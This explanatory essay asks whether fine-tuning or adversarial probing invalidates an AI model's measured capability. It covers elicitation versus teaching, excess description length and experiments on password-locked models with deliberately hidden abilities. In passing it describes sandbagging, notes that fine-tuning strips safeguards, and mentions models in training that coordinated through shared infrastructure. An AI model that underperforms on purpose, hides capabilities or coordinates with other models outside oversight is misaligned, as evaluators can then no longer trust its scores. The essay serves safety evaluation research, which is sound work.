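# Whether fine-tuning or adversarial probing of a model invalidates its measured capabilities

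## What a capability score claims, and how models are altered to obtain one

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or finding flaws in software. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and outside researchers run them too, often to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Evaluators frequently search for prompts that bring out better answers, switch off the model's refusals, edit its internal workings while it runs, or train a copy of it on the task. The resulting score describes the altered version, and it is not obvious what one can conclude from it about the original.

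A small amount of training can greatly change a language model's test score. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem raised its score on the MATH500 test from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, produced the same 73.6%. One problem can hardly contain the mathematics for several hundred others, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability it needed. Both scores are still correct, since anyone using the model without the extra training would have had a model that scored 36.0%. Which score matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

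### Weights, activations and training

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The weights determine how the model turns input into output. The input, called the prompt, is the user's question together with any instructions and the conversation so far. The program uses the prompt and the weights to compute a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, and from these a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the program computes new activations each time.

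Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad base of information. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, targeted set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show good answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. The reward may come from human judgement or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct, as in the one-problem experiment.

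The public normally uses a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components to models such as GPT-5. A system may also have a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in many steps.

### The alterations, from shallow to deep

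*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods for eliciting more capability from a model by whether they change the input, the activations or the weights. Evaluators also switch off safeguards, which fits these categories less neatly.

Prompt search leaves the model's weights unchanged. The evaluator rewords the question, adds worked examples, or asks for step-by-step reasoning. In adversarial versions, an algorithm tries many strings and keeps whatever works, including strings that look like gibberish to a human. Better scaffolding, more tools and extra attempts belong at this level too, because they don't change the weights either.

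Developers train most released models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a failure on a test even when the model could have answered correctly. An evaluator with the developer's cooperation can turn off the system's filters or test a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a test meant to bound the risk should use a model whose safeguards do not suppress its capabilities, because anyone who obtains the weights can easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Turning off a filter is a shallow change, but making a helpful-only model usually takes training or an activation edit, so it alters the model as deeply as those methods do.

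An activation edit changes a model's intermediate values as it runs, for instance by adding or removing a particular pattern at one layer. The weights do not change, so the model returns to its original behavior as soon as the evaluator stops editing.

Training the weights is the deepest way to alter a model. It ranges from a few steps on a handful of examples to a run so large that the result is effectively a different model.

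However, the depth of an alteration is a poor guide to how much new material it brings in. Che and colleagues include fine-tuning on general text unrelated to the tested subject, which changes the weights but supplies nothing relevant. A prompt containing a textbook chapter supplies a good deal of relevant material without changing any weights.

### Whether testing changes the model

"Invalidate" can refer to two separate worries. One is that testing changes the model being tested, as when a pupil takes the same exam twice and remembers the questions. The other is that the altered copy's score may not indicate what the original model can do.

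Testing disturbs a language model much less than it disturbs a person. If the weights are fixed and every conversation starts fresh, adversarial prompts don't change the model, no matter how many it receives. Fine-tuning does change weights, but the evaluator works on a copy and leaves the original unchanged.

There are exceptions. Some systems have persistent memory, so notes that an agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools) makes in one run can affect the next. Test questions can end up in the training data of a later model, whose score then partly reflects having seen them; evaluators call this contamination. Developers also keep updating systems after release, so the product in use some months after a test may not be the one evaluators tested. Isolation between runs can also fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington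 think tank CSIS, mentions models in training at OpenAI that used shared infrastructure to coordinate with one another.

A subtler problem is that an evaluator can inflate a score without changing the model, by trying many prompts and reporting only the best result. Suppose fifty prompts each have a true success rate of 30% and are scored on a test of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.6 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best will be around 40%, which is ten points above the true rate by chance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the general form of this problem, in which researchers keep adapting to the same test data until the models are no longer independent of it. In prompt search, evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

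### Four claims that a score may support

The worry about what the copy's score implies for the original cannot have one answer, because evaluators use scores to support at least four different claims:

1. The released system performs at this level in ordinary use.
2. A user could bring the system to this level by prompting alone.
3. Someone able to train the model could bring it to this level at a stated cost.
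4. The model already contains the ability, whether or not anyone has found a way to bring it out.

For ordinary use, the relevant figure in the opening case is the 30%, provided that the evaluator asked the questions roughly as users would. The 70% hardly matters. Even the 30% may overstate the product's performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

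It is harder to establish what a user could get from the model by prompting. Users of a chat product cannot change the weights, so the trained copy is only indirect evidence. The evaluator could put the same worked solutions into the prompt. If the unaltered model then scored 70% on fresh problems, that would establish the claim without the copy. If it scored lower, some other prompt might still succeed. Che and colleagues propose using trained copies as a cautious estimate of what untried prompts could achieve. In their experiments, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on nearly every model. But all of those models were derived from a single model of modest size, so the result is encouraging but does not guarantee that the pattern holds for other models.

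The 70% is direct evidence for the claim about someone able to train the model, because the evaluator has carried out the procedure the claim is about and knows what it required, in this case a few worked solutions. Whether the training uncovered an old ability or supplied a new one makes no difference to this claim, since the person who did it ends up with the same capable model. The evaluator still needs to check who could do the training. Anyone can train a model whose weights are available for download, but training other models requires access to a fine-tuning service or stealing the weights.

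Only the claim about what the model already contains depends on where the improvement came from, and the 70% is ambiguous evidence for that claim. Theorists have tried to make the idea precise by distinguishing a model that exhibits a capability, meaning it performs well on questions as given, from one that possesses the capability but needs a suitable prompt to show it. Two scores alone are not enough to determine which description fits the original model.

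### Validity belongs to the inference

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) takes its definition of validity from the professional standards for psychological and educational testing, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. The paper gives the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is reasonable to infer that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the skills overlap. The same score gives much weaker support for the conclusion that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Validity therefore has to be judged for each conclusion drawn from a score, not for the score alone.

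Freiesleben and Zezulka put the structure in a short formula:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, I is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and A is the set of further assumptions that would justify that inference. The evaluator's job is to write down I, identify the assumptions A must include, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow I if the evidence is weak.

In the opening case, M is the fact that the trained copy solved 70% of the test. Any inference I from M requires assuming that the test problems are a fair sample of their kind, that there are enough of them, and that they are independent of both the model and the way it was altered. If the few worked solutions used in training came from the test itself, the 70% is not even a good estimate of how the copy would do on new problems. These assumptions are nearly enough to infer that anyone with these solutions and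 access to the weights could get a model that scores about 70%. To infer that the original model already had the ability to score 70%, A must also include the assumption that the training did not supply that ability, which is the point in dispute. Altering the model therefore casts doubt only on the second inference.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on the adversarial testing of AI systems, argues that using the same procedure for every model is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, identical fine-tuning might raise two models' scores from 30% to 70% for different reasons. The first model might have been trained on the subject in pre-training and need only a small adjustment, while the second might learn the subject for the first time from the fine-tuning examples.

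Some people hold that validity is a property of the measuring instrument or its results, rather than of inferences. On this view, a test is valid if, for example, the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the correspondence account and regard the two views as complementary. The choice between them makes little difference here, because someone who holds the correspondence account still has to ask what caused the copy's 70%, and whether that cause was present in the original.

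Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, show why the question resists a purely statistical answer. Classical test theory treats a score as true ability plus random error, and random error averages out over enough questions. For language models they consider a longer sum more realistic:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

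Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question, and εᵢ is random error. The terms between θᵢ and εᵢ are systematic shifts caused by the wording of the question (s), settings such as how randomly the model picks words (r), and context such as standing instructions (g). These shifts do not average out when every question comes in the same format, so adding more badly posed questions makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

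The equation also allows two explanations when training raises a model's score from 30% to 70%. θ might have been 70% from the start, and the way of asking lowered the score by 40 points until training removed the handicap. Or θ might have been 30%, and training raised it. Deciding between them takes evidence beyond the two scores, such as whether a different prompt gets the original model to 70%, or whether the training examples contained what the test requires. Jo and Wilson make a parallel point about wording, that the effects of natural rewordings cannot be separated from ability unless one assumes they average to zero.

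### Lower bounds and the two ways of going wrong

A score from an unaltered model is a lower bound on its capability. A model that finds a class of software flaw has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still have the ability. It may have misread the question, refused, run out of attempts, or deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging. Evaluators also cannot try every prompt because, as Che and colleagues point out, there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the units of text a model reads) than particles in the known universe.

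A score is a meaningful lower bound on a model's capability only under some conditions. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 30% would show very little ability. And if the training data included the test questions, the model's correct answers show that it can recall them, which may not be the ability the evaluator meant to measure.

A lower bound can be far below a model's true capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2. In the original run, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model new scaffolding without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The original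 5% was correct as a lower bound but would have been badly wrong as an estimate of the model's limit.

This is the error of too little elicitation. Elicitation is any procedure that tries to raise a model's score to match what the model can already do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best. This seems right as a statement about everything a model contains. Fine-tuning narrows the gap between score and capability but doesn't close it. They note that it requires examples to train on, which evaluators will lack if the ability goes beyond what any human can demonstrate.

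The conclusion is less bleak for claims about what people could do with a model. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this, saying that for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, provided that the evaluators are better at it than the attackers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly defines elicitation as aiming for the score that someone could probably reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. The resulting bound holds only for a given amount of effort. Google DeepMind acknowledges that choosing this amount is a judgement call, since there is always some further way to improve a model's performance and so no clear point at which to stop. It thinks that trying to outdo every likely attacker would probably be too conservative to be a good use of effort.

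The opposite error is teaching, where the alteration gives the model an ability it lacked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which tests elicitation on models trained to do well only when the prompt contains a password, distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits existing capabilities from very large fine-tuning runs that teach new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) says that knowing which of the two a training run has done is essential for capability evaluation. Teaching makes it false to claim that the original model already had the ability. It doesn't undermine a claim about what an attacker could achieve by training, provided the evaluator used no more resources than the attacker could, because the attacker could also teach the model.

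Because of these two errors, a trained copy's score may overstate the capability the original contained, if the training taught the copy something new, or understate it, if the training was clumsy or damaged other skills the test needs. In the opening case, the evaluator can say with some confidence that the original contained enough capability to score at least 30%. The 70% is not an upper bound on what the original could have scored, and it is a lower bound only if the evaluator can argue that the training did not teach the copy anything new.

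A small training run is some evidence that fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had. It is hard to see how one mathematics problem could teach a model to solve nearly 200 others that it had been getting wrong. But even a very small run can teach something new. A model can learn to open a safe from one sentence containing the combination, which no amount of prompting would have drawn out beforehand. A handful of worked solutions can likewise teach a trick that happens to solve half the test. An evaluator therefore has to examine both the training examples and the test to judge how their content is related.

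## Theories of the difference between revealing a capability and teaching it

Training can teach a model only what it lacked, so distinguishing teaching from elicitation requires an account of what it means to have a capability. Several accounts exist, and all of them imply that a model has a capability if it answers correctly whenever asked. They differ on the case that matters here, a model that fails until an evaluator trains it a little and then does well.

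### Exhibiting, possessing and trying

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives what it calls an informal account of the difference between possessing a capability and exhibiting it on questions as given. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In the paper's example, translating single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary, because any model that can look up a word would then pass.

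Many prompts fall between those two. Ten translated words that show the model what kind of answer to give seem harmless, so long as the test uses other words. A list of rules for converting endings (-té becomes -ty, -ique becomes -ic) is harder to classify. It contains none of the answers, yet it would let a model with no French turn *liberté* into *liberty* and score some points. The paper sets no threshold, and probably no single threshold would suit every task.

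The paper's definition counts only capabilities that prompts can elicit, so a fine-tuned copy's success does not by itself show that the original model had the capability. The paper accepts this consequence. Its definition covers capabilities that someone could misuse through prompting or that a misaligned model could use for its own ends. It leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, and this omission matters once people can download the weights.

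*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also counts a capability as absent if the model needs training to acquire it, and as latent if prompting or steering (an activation edit) can bring it out. One good prompt is not enough to show that a capability is present. The model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, must stay well above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. A gibberish prompt that works only when reproduced exactly would fail that condition.

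Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach the question through the philosophy of human abilities. They start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions, including some choice of prompt. They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

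On a traditional analysis of human ability, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models by saying that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions. An evaluator can test for trying by varying the input. If the model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that outputs 57 on command fails, because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and scores the model on the rest.

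This gives a principled reason to exclude the dictionary prompt, but the evaluator has to choose the variation carefully. A model with a dictionary in its prompt would pass the obvious checks, since its answer changes when the French word changes and stays the same when the request is reworded. To test whether the model is looking words up, the evaluator can swap two dictionary entries. If the answers follow the swap, the model is using the dictionary, and its score is not evidence that it knows French.

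Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they count a fine-tuned copy as a different model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. They still treat the copy as indirect evidence of what the original can do. If fine-tuning produces the capability with very little computation compared with the original training, that suggests the original could already do the task. They propose the amount of computation as a possible measure of how hard the capability is to elicit.

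The account works well for the training that makes models refuse. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, such training makes the model try less often but doesn't change how well it does when it tries. If they are right, removing the refusals changes only how often the model tries, so the score of the resulting "helpful-only" copy is also a valid measure of the original model's capability.

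They admit one awkward case, in which the training works so well that no prompt could ever make the model attempt the task. It would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix they consider is to require that the model could succeed through some action it has a real probability of taking.

Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem for Harding and Sharadin's test. A model that imitates a weaker one gives wrong answers that still vary with the question, so the test could easily count them as honest attempts. They acknowledge that an evaluator cannot determine what best explains an output from behavior alone, and may have to look inside the model.

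Suppose no known prompt can make a model translate French, but the model translates well after ten minutes of fine-tuning. Under *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the capability was absent if activation edits also fail. Under the reasonable-prompt definition, the model had the capability only if some prompt would have worked, and nobody knows whether one would. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model could probably translate all along. All three conclusions fit the same observations, so an evaluator who reports that the original model "had" the capability should say in which sense.

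### What counts as doing the task, and whose actions matter

An evaluator also has to specify whether the task is to get a result by any means or to get it the way a person would, because these are different capabilities. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a model can reach a very high score in an arcade game. Training on recordings of expert players tests whether the model can learn their skills, while reinforcement learning rewards anything that raises the score, including exploiting a bug that gives points. A copy trained on the recordings might fail where a copy trained by reward succeeds, and the two results would not conflict. Exploiting the bug matters if a high score stands for some harm, because every route to that harm matters, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether the model could replace a skilled worker.

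*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on the dangerous performance a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do itself if something it encounters in use unlocks dangerous behavior that the evaluation missed.

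Teaching does not invalidate a test meant to bound what a human adversary could do with a model, since the adversary could teach the model too. But a model in ordinary use does not get the evaluator's training. If that training gave the fine-tuned copy a new skill while preserving everything the original could do, the copy's score is still an upper limit on the original's capability, but a loose one, so the evaluator may raise a false alarm. She would underestimate the original only if the training failed to bring out something the original could do.

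### Counting the bits that training supplies

The content of the training set can sometimes rule out teaching. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on fifty French words with their translations and tests it on two hundred unrelated words. The meanings of words are largely arbitrary, so the fifty pairs contain almost nothing about the other two hundred, and a high score has to come from French that the model already knew. This argument does not work for skills that follow a rule. Fifty multiplication problems contain the method for solving the next two hundred, if the model can extract it. Testing on separate problems rules out memorization of the answers, but the model could still have learned the method during training.

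*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* tries to measure how much information a training run extracts from its examples. Its measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from the theory of data compression. The better a model predicts an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send that answer to someone who has the same model. The number of bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and it equals the model's loss on that example. A correct answer assigned a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one assigned 93% takes about 0.1 bits.

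The paper explains the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the initial model, and they have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Alice sends Bob the first answer, using the model's prediction to shorten the message. Both then train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining answer, using the updated model each time. Bob ends up with the trained model even though Alice never sent him any weights.

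This procedure is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the model's losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Some of that total reflects uncertainty that the training never removed, because the final model will still be a little unsure about new questions. EDL subtracts this part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

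Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on fresh test questions. If training makes several passes through the examples, only the losses from the first pass enter the sum, and later passes affect the result only through L. The result estimates how many bits of generalizable information the model absorbed, meaning information that helps it with questions outside the training set.

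A hypothetical case shows how this can separate two runs with the same scores. Two models each train once through 100 yes/no examples. Both start at a loss of 1 bit, which is equivalent to guessing, and end at 0.1 bits. In the sudden run, the loss stays at 1 bit for four examples and then immediately drops to 0.1. In the gradual run, it falls evenly over all 100 examples.

| | Sudden run | Gradual run |
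|---|---|---|
| Bits to send the 100 answers | 4 × 1 + 96 × 0.1 = 13.6 | about 100 × 0.55 = 55 |
| Bits the final model would need for 100 new answers | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| EDL | 3.6 | about 45 |
| EDL per example over 100 examples | 0.036 | about 0.45 |
| EDL per example if training stops after 10 | 0.36 | about 0.05 |

The sudden run absorbed 3.6 bits and the gradual run about 45, so the sudden run looks like elicitation and the gradual run like teaching. Comparing only their scores before and after training would not show this difference.

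The last two rows show how EDL per example changes as the training set grows, which the paper uses as another sign to distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, it falls, because nearly all the gain comes from the first few examples. In teaching, it may rise for a while. The paper attributes this to many tasks being made of separate pieces, most of which the model must see before it can do the whole task. If a task has 50 equally common pieces, it takes about 225 random examples on average to see every piece at least once. Until then, each new example can make the earlier ones more useful.

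### Where the measure can mislead

The paper uses several simplified cases to show what EDL does and does not capture. If the labels are random, EDL averages zero. Memorizing the training set does not help the model predict new labels, so the final model needs as many bits for each one as a guesser would. An evaluator can therefore check the measurement by shuffling the answers and training again. If EDL is still well above zero, either the shuffled data contain some structure or the measurement is wrong.

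A single example can greatly change a model's answers by selecting among things the model can already do. The paper gives the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" The model could correctly reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows it which kind of reply to give. If a model is uncertain among m equally likely rules, an example that fits only one of them removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits when there are eight rules.

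The same example need not add 3 bits to EDL. The paper caps an example's contribution at the entropy of its label, which is at most 1 bit for a yes/no answer. This cap is best read as applying to averages, since under the paper's formula an answer to which the model gave a low probability can add more than 1 bit. In either case, a few bits can activate an ability that would take far more bits to describe.

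A model that is only learning the format of the answers can look as if it already knew the task. If the correct output always has the form "The answer is X", the model can learn the phrase from a few examples, so its loss falls quickly at first even if it has learned nothing yet about how to find X. EDL per example may fall during this stage and rise later, when the model starts to learn the task. An evaluator who stopped early would see only the fall and might conclude that the model already had the ability. The paper recommends counting the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

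A broad test can also hide new learning in a narrow area. If training teaches the model a rule that saves 1 bit per question but applies to only 1% of the test questions, the average improvement is one hundredth of a bit per question, and EDL will be correspondingly small. An evaluator worried about a rare and dangerous skill would be safer measuring EDL on questions about that skill alone.

EDL also depends on the training procedure. For example, a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, might worsen the early predictions but produce a better final model. Two laboratories could therefore obtain different values from the same model and examples. The paper describes this dependence as appropriate, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. However, comparisons between models are informative only if the procedure is the same.

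The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. The experiment in which training on one mathematics problem doubled a small model's score used reinforcement learning, so EDL cannot yet be used to determine whether the gain came from elicitation. EDL also does not show how a model's predictions improved, because the same value could come from understanding the task or from exploiting a statistical regularity in the answers.

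A model can learn the combination to a safe from one sentence, which shows a more basic difficulty with reading a low EDL as evidence of elicitation. A six-digit combination has a million possibilities, so it takes about 20 bits to encode the first time and almost none after the model has learned it. Repeating the sentence adds almost nothing to EDL, so EDL per example falls as the training set grows, just as it does in elicitation.

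EDL counts the bits the model absorbed, and a small piece of knowledge takes few bits even if it is new. To infer elicitation from a low EDL, one must therefore also assume that the capability is too large to have come from so few bits.

### How little training a latent ability needs

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses EDL to study actual models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching the ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The results cover several model families and sizes, and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

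*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, which used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data increased, excess description length (EDL) per token fell steadily in cases the researchers classed as elicitation, but rose at first in cases they classed as teaching. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

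In the preview's most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then trained it on the target task. This preparation changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The result is better evidence than the pattern alone because the researchers knew the model had the earlier skill, having taught it themselves.

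The experiments also looked at how much information a limited number of weights can absorb. An evaluator can train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, instead of adjusting every weight in the model. If the adapter has to store too much information, it performs worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in elicitation, compared with more than 1 bit in teaching. These thresholds are empirical, and the paper's theory does not yet explain their values.

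*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compares full fine-tuning with training only a limited number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights could close up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. The pattern held across several task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

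If each weight takes up 32 bits, the smaller figure of 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is less than a short paragraph of text. In practice, training uses only a fraction of that capacity, so a model could hardly learn a broad new subject in that space. The figure for 95% is weaker evidence, because 10,000 weights could hold up to 40,000 bytes, about the length of a long essay. That is still tiny compared with the whole model, but it is enough room for many facts or a useful method.

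The result also depends on what caused the gap. A pretrained model with no further training may have learned the answer to a question but continue the text differently, for instance with another question. Some of the gap that the 100 weights recover could therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form. In that case the comparison would still show elicitation, but of a less interesting kind, and would provide little evidence about whether full fine-tuning had taught the model anything about the subject.

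Other studies find that small changes can account for much of the improvement from training. A study by an alumnus of the MATS research training programme used the smallest version of a common type of adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of the fully fine-tuned model's performance on reasoning benchmarks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that, in the largest models it tested, setting fewer than 0.05% of the weights to zero and changing nothing else can match full fine-tuning, both supervised and by reinforcement learning.

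Deleting weights adds no new values to a model, but it could still teach the model something, because the choice of which weights to delete can carry information. The paper reports that the trained list of deletions is several thousand times smaller than the full model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the list could still take up a few megabytes, enough to hold the text of several novels. Training may not have used that capacity to store anything new, but the small proportion of deleted weights does not rule out teaching in the way that a change of 400 bytes nearly does.

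The amount of training is informative only relative to the model being trained. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The obvious interpretation is that only the largest model had the underlying ability.

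However, the one-problem experiment produced a large gain in a model with 1.5 billion weights. That model had specialised in mathematics, and reinforcement learning let it build on its own solutions instead of copying those of a much stronger model. The smaller models in the study of 29 solutions may have lacked the ability, or they may have been unable to imitate these particular examples, and an evaluator cannot tell which from a failed fine-tuning run.

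### Whether the line is sharp

The thresholds differ a hundredfold, and EDL per example falls in one case but first rises in the other. Both differences suggest two distinct processes. If most real training runs fell clearly into one group or the other, evaluators could treat elicitation and teaching as separate categories, even if intermediate cases were possible.

There are also good reasons to expect real cases between elicitation and teaching. One experiment described above prepared a model by teaching it a relevant skill. If full preparation turns teaching into elicitation, half as much should presumably have an intermediate effect, and the theory gives no point at which the model starts to have the capability. The study that trained randomly chosen weights also found a smooth relationship. Its results fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off.

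A model can have a capability unreliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given problem within a computing budget. It treats success as practically impossible below a very low threshold and reliable above a higher one. Between the two thresholds are problems that the model sometimes solves.

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%. The original model could already produce a correct solution, so the training did not have to supply one. But the original would have failed 98% of the time for anyone who needed the answer on the first attempt. With 100 independent attempts, it would have succeeded at least once about 87% of the time. Whether the original "could" solve the problem therefore depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator allows, and on whether someone can recognise the correct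 answer among the failures.

A single training run can also both reveal capabilities and teach new ones. A model trained on laboratory procedures might immediately pick up the answer format, become better at recalling chemistry from pre-training, and learn a few entirely new steps. *Bits That Count* allows for this when it describes EDL as identifying the predominant learning mechanism. The predominant mechanism may not be the one that matters most for safety. If the original model could not give usable instructions only because it did not know the new steps, then a training run that was 95% elicitation and 5% teaching would still have given it a dangerous new capability.

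Elicitation and teaching seem best treated as the ends of a scale, with many cases close to one end or the other. An evaluator who reports that a copy reached 70% after absorbing 4 bits from its examples tells readers more than one who only calls the result elicitation, because readers can then judge whether 4 bits could plausibly have supplied what the test required. To find out how reliable such judgements are, researchers need models whose abilities before the training are already known.

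## Experiments on models with a capability hidden on purpose

Some researchers have built models whose abilities they know in advance. They train a capable model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. Such a model is called password-locked. They then try to raise the model's score without the password and compare the result with its score when the password is given.

The comparison works because the password contains no information about the task. If a model solves hard mathematics problems only when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence, the ability must already be in its weights. The experimenter can therefore tell whether an elicitation method's estimate of that ability is right, too low or too high.

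The mark can be written as a recovery fraction:

R = (E − L) / (P − L)

Here E is the score after elicitation, L is the locked model's score, and P is its score with the password. Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password. A method that raises its score to 50% has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, so R is 0.75. R is 0 if the method recovered nothing and 1 if it recovered as much as the password does. A negative value means the alteration made the model worse. A value above 1 means the altered copy scored higher than the original does with the password, and this case matters most for whether fine-tuning inflates a score.

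### How to lock a model

The design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two co-authors. They collect answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then train the strong model to give its own answer when the prompt contains the password and the weaker model's answer when it doesn't. Most of the prompts paired with the weaker model's answers contain a wrong password, so the strong model has to learn the right one instead of responding to any odd sentence.

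Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: writing programs, solving problems from the MATH test, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The strong models had about 7 billion weights, and on the first three tasks they learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion and is very bad at mathematics.

The researchers used separate problems to lock the model, to try to unlock it and to run the final test, so memorized answers could not have raised the scores.

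### What a few demonstrations recovered

In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on correct solutions brought the locked models close to the scores they reached with the password. A single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions recovered little more than four did. Multiple-choice questions required many more examples, and the locked model needed a few hundred on MMLU.

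Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize. Under the measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a choice among four options contributes at most 2 bits on average, whereas a program can be hundreds of tokens long.

In the MMLU experiment, the model demonstrably had the ability all along, but bringing it out still took hundreds of examples. So a long training run on many examples does not show that the training taught the model anything.

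Explaining mistakes in code was the exception among the tasks with long answers. Fine-tuning on the reference explanations left the model well below its password score, however many the researchers used. Training it on explanations written by the strong model brought it very close to that score. The researchers think the locked model had trouble imitating the reference explanations, perhaps because reinforcement learning had taught the strong model a better way to do the task than they showed. An evaluator without the password would have seen the score level off and might have taken that level for the model's limit.

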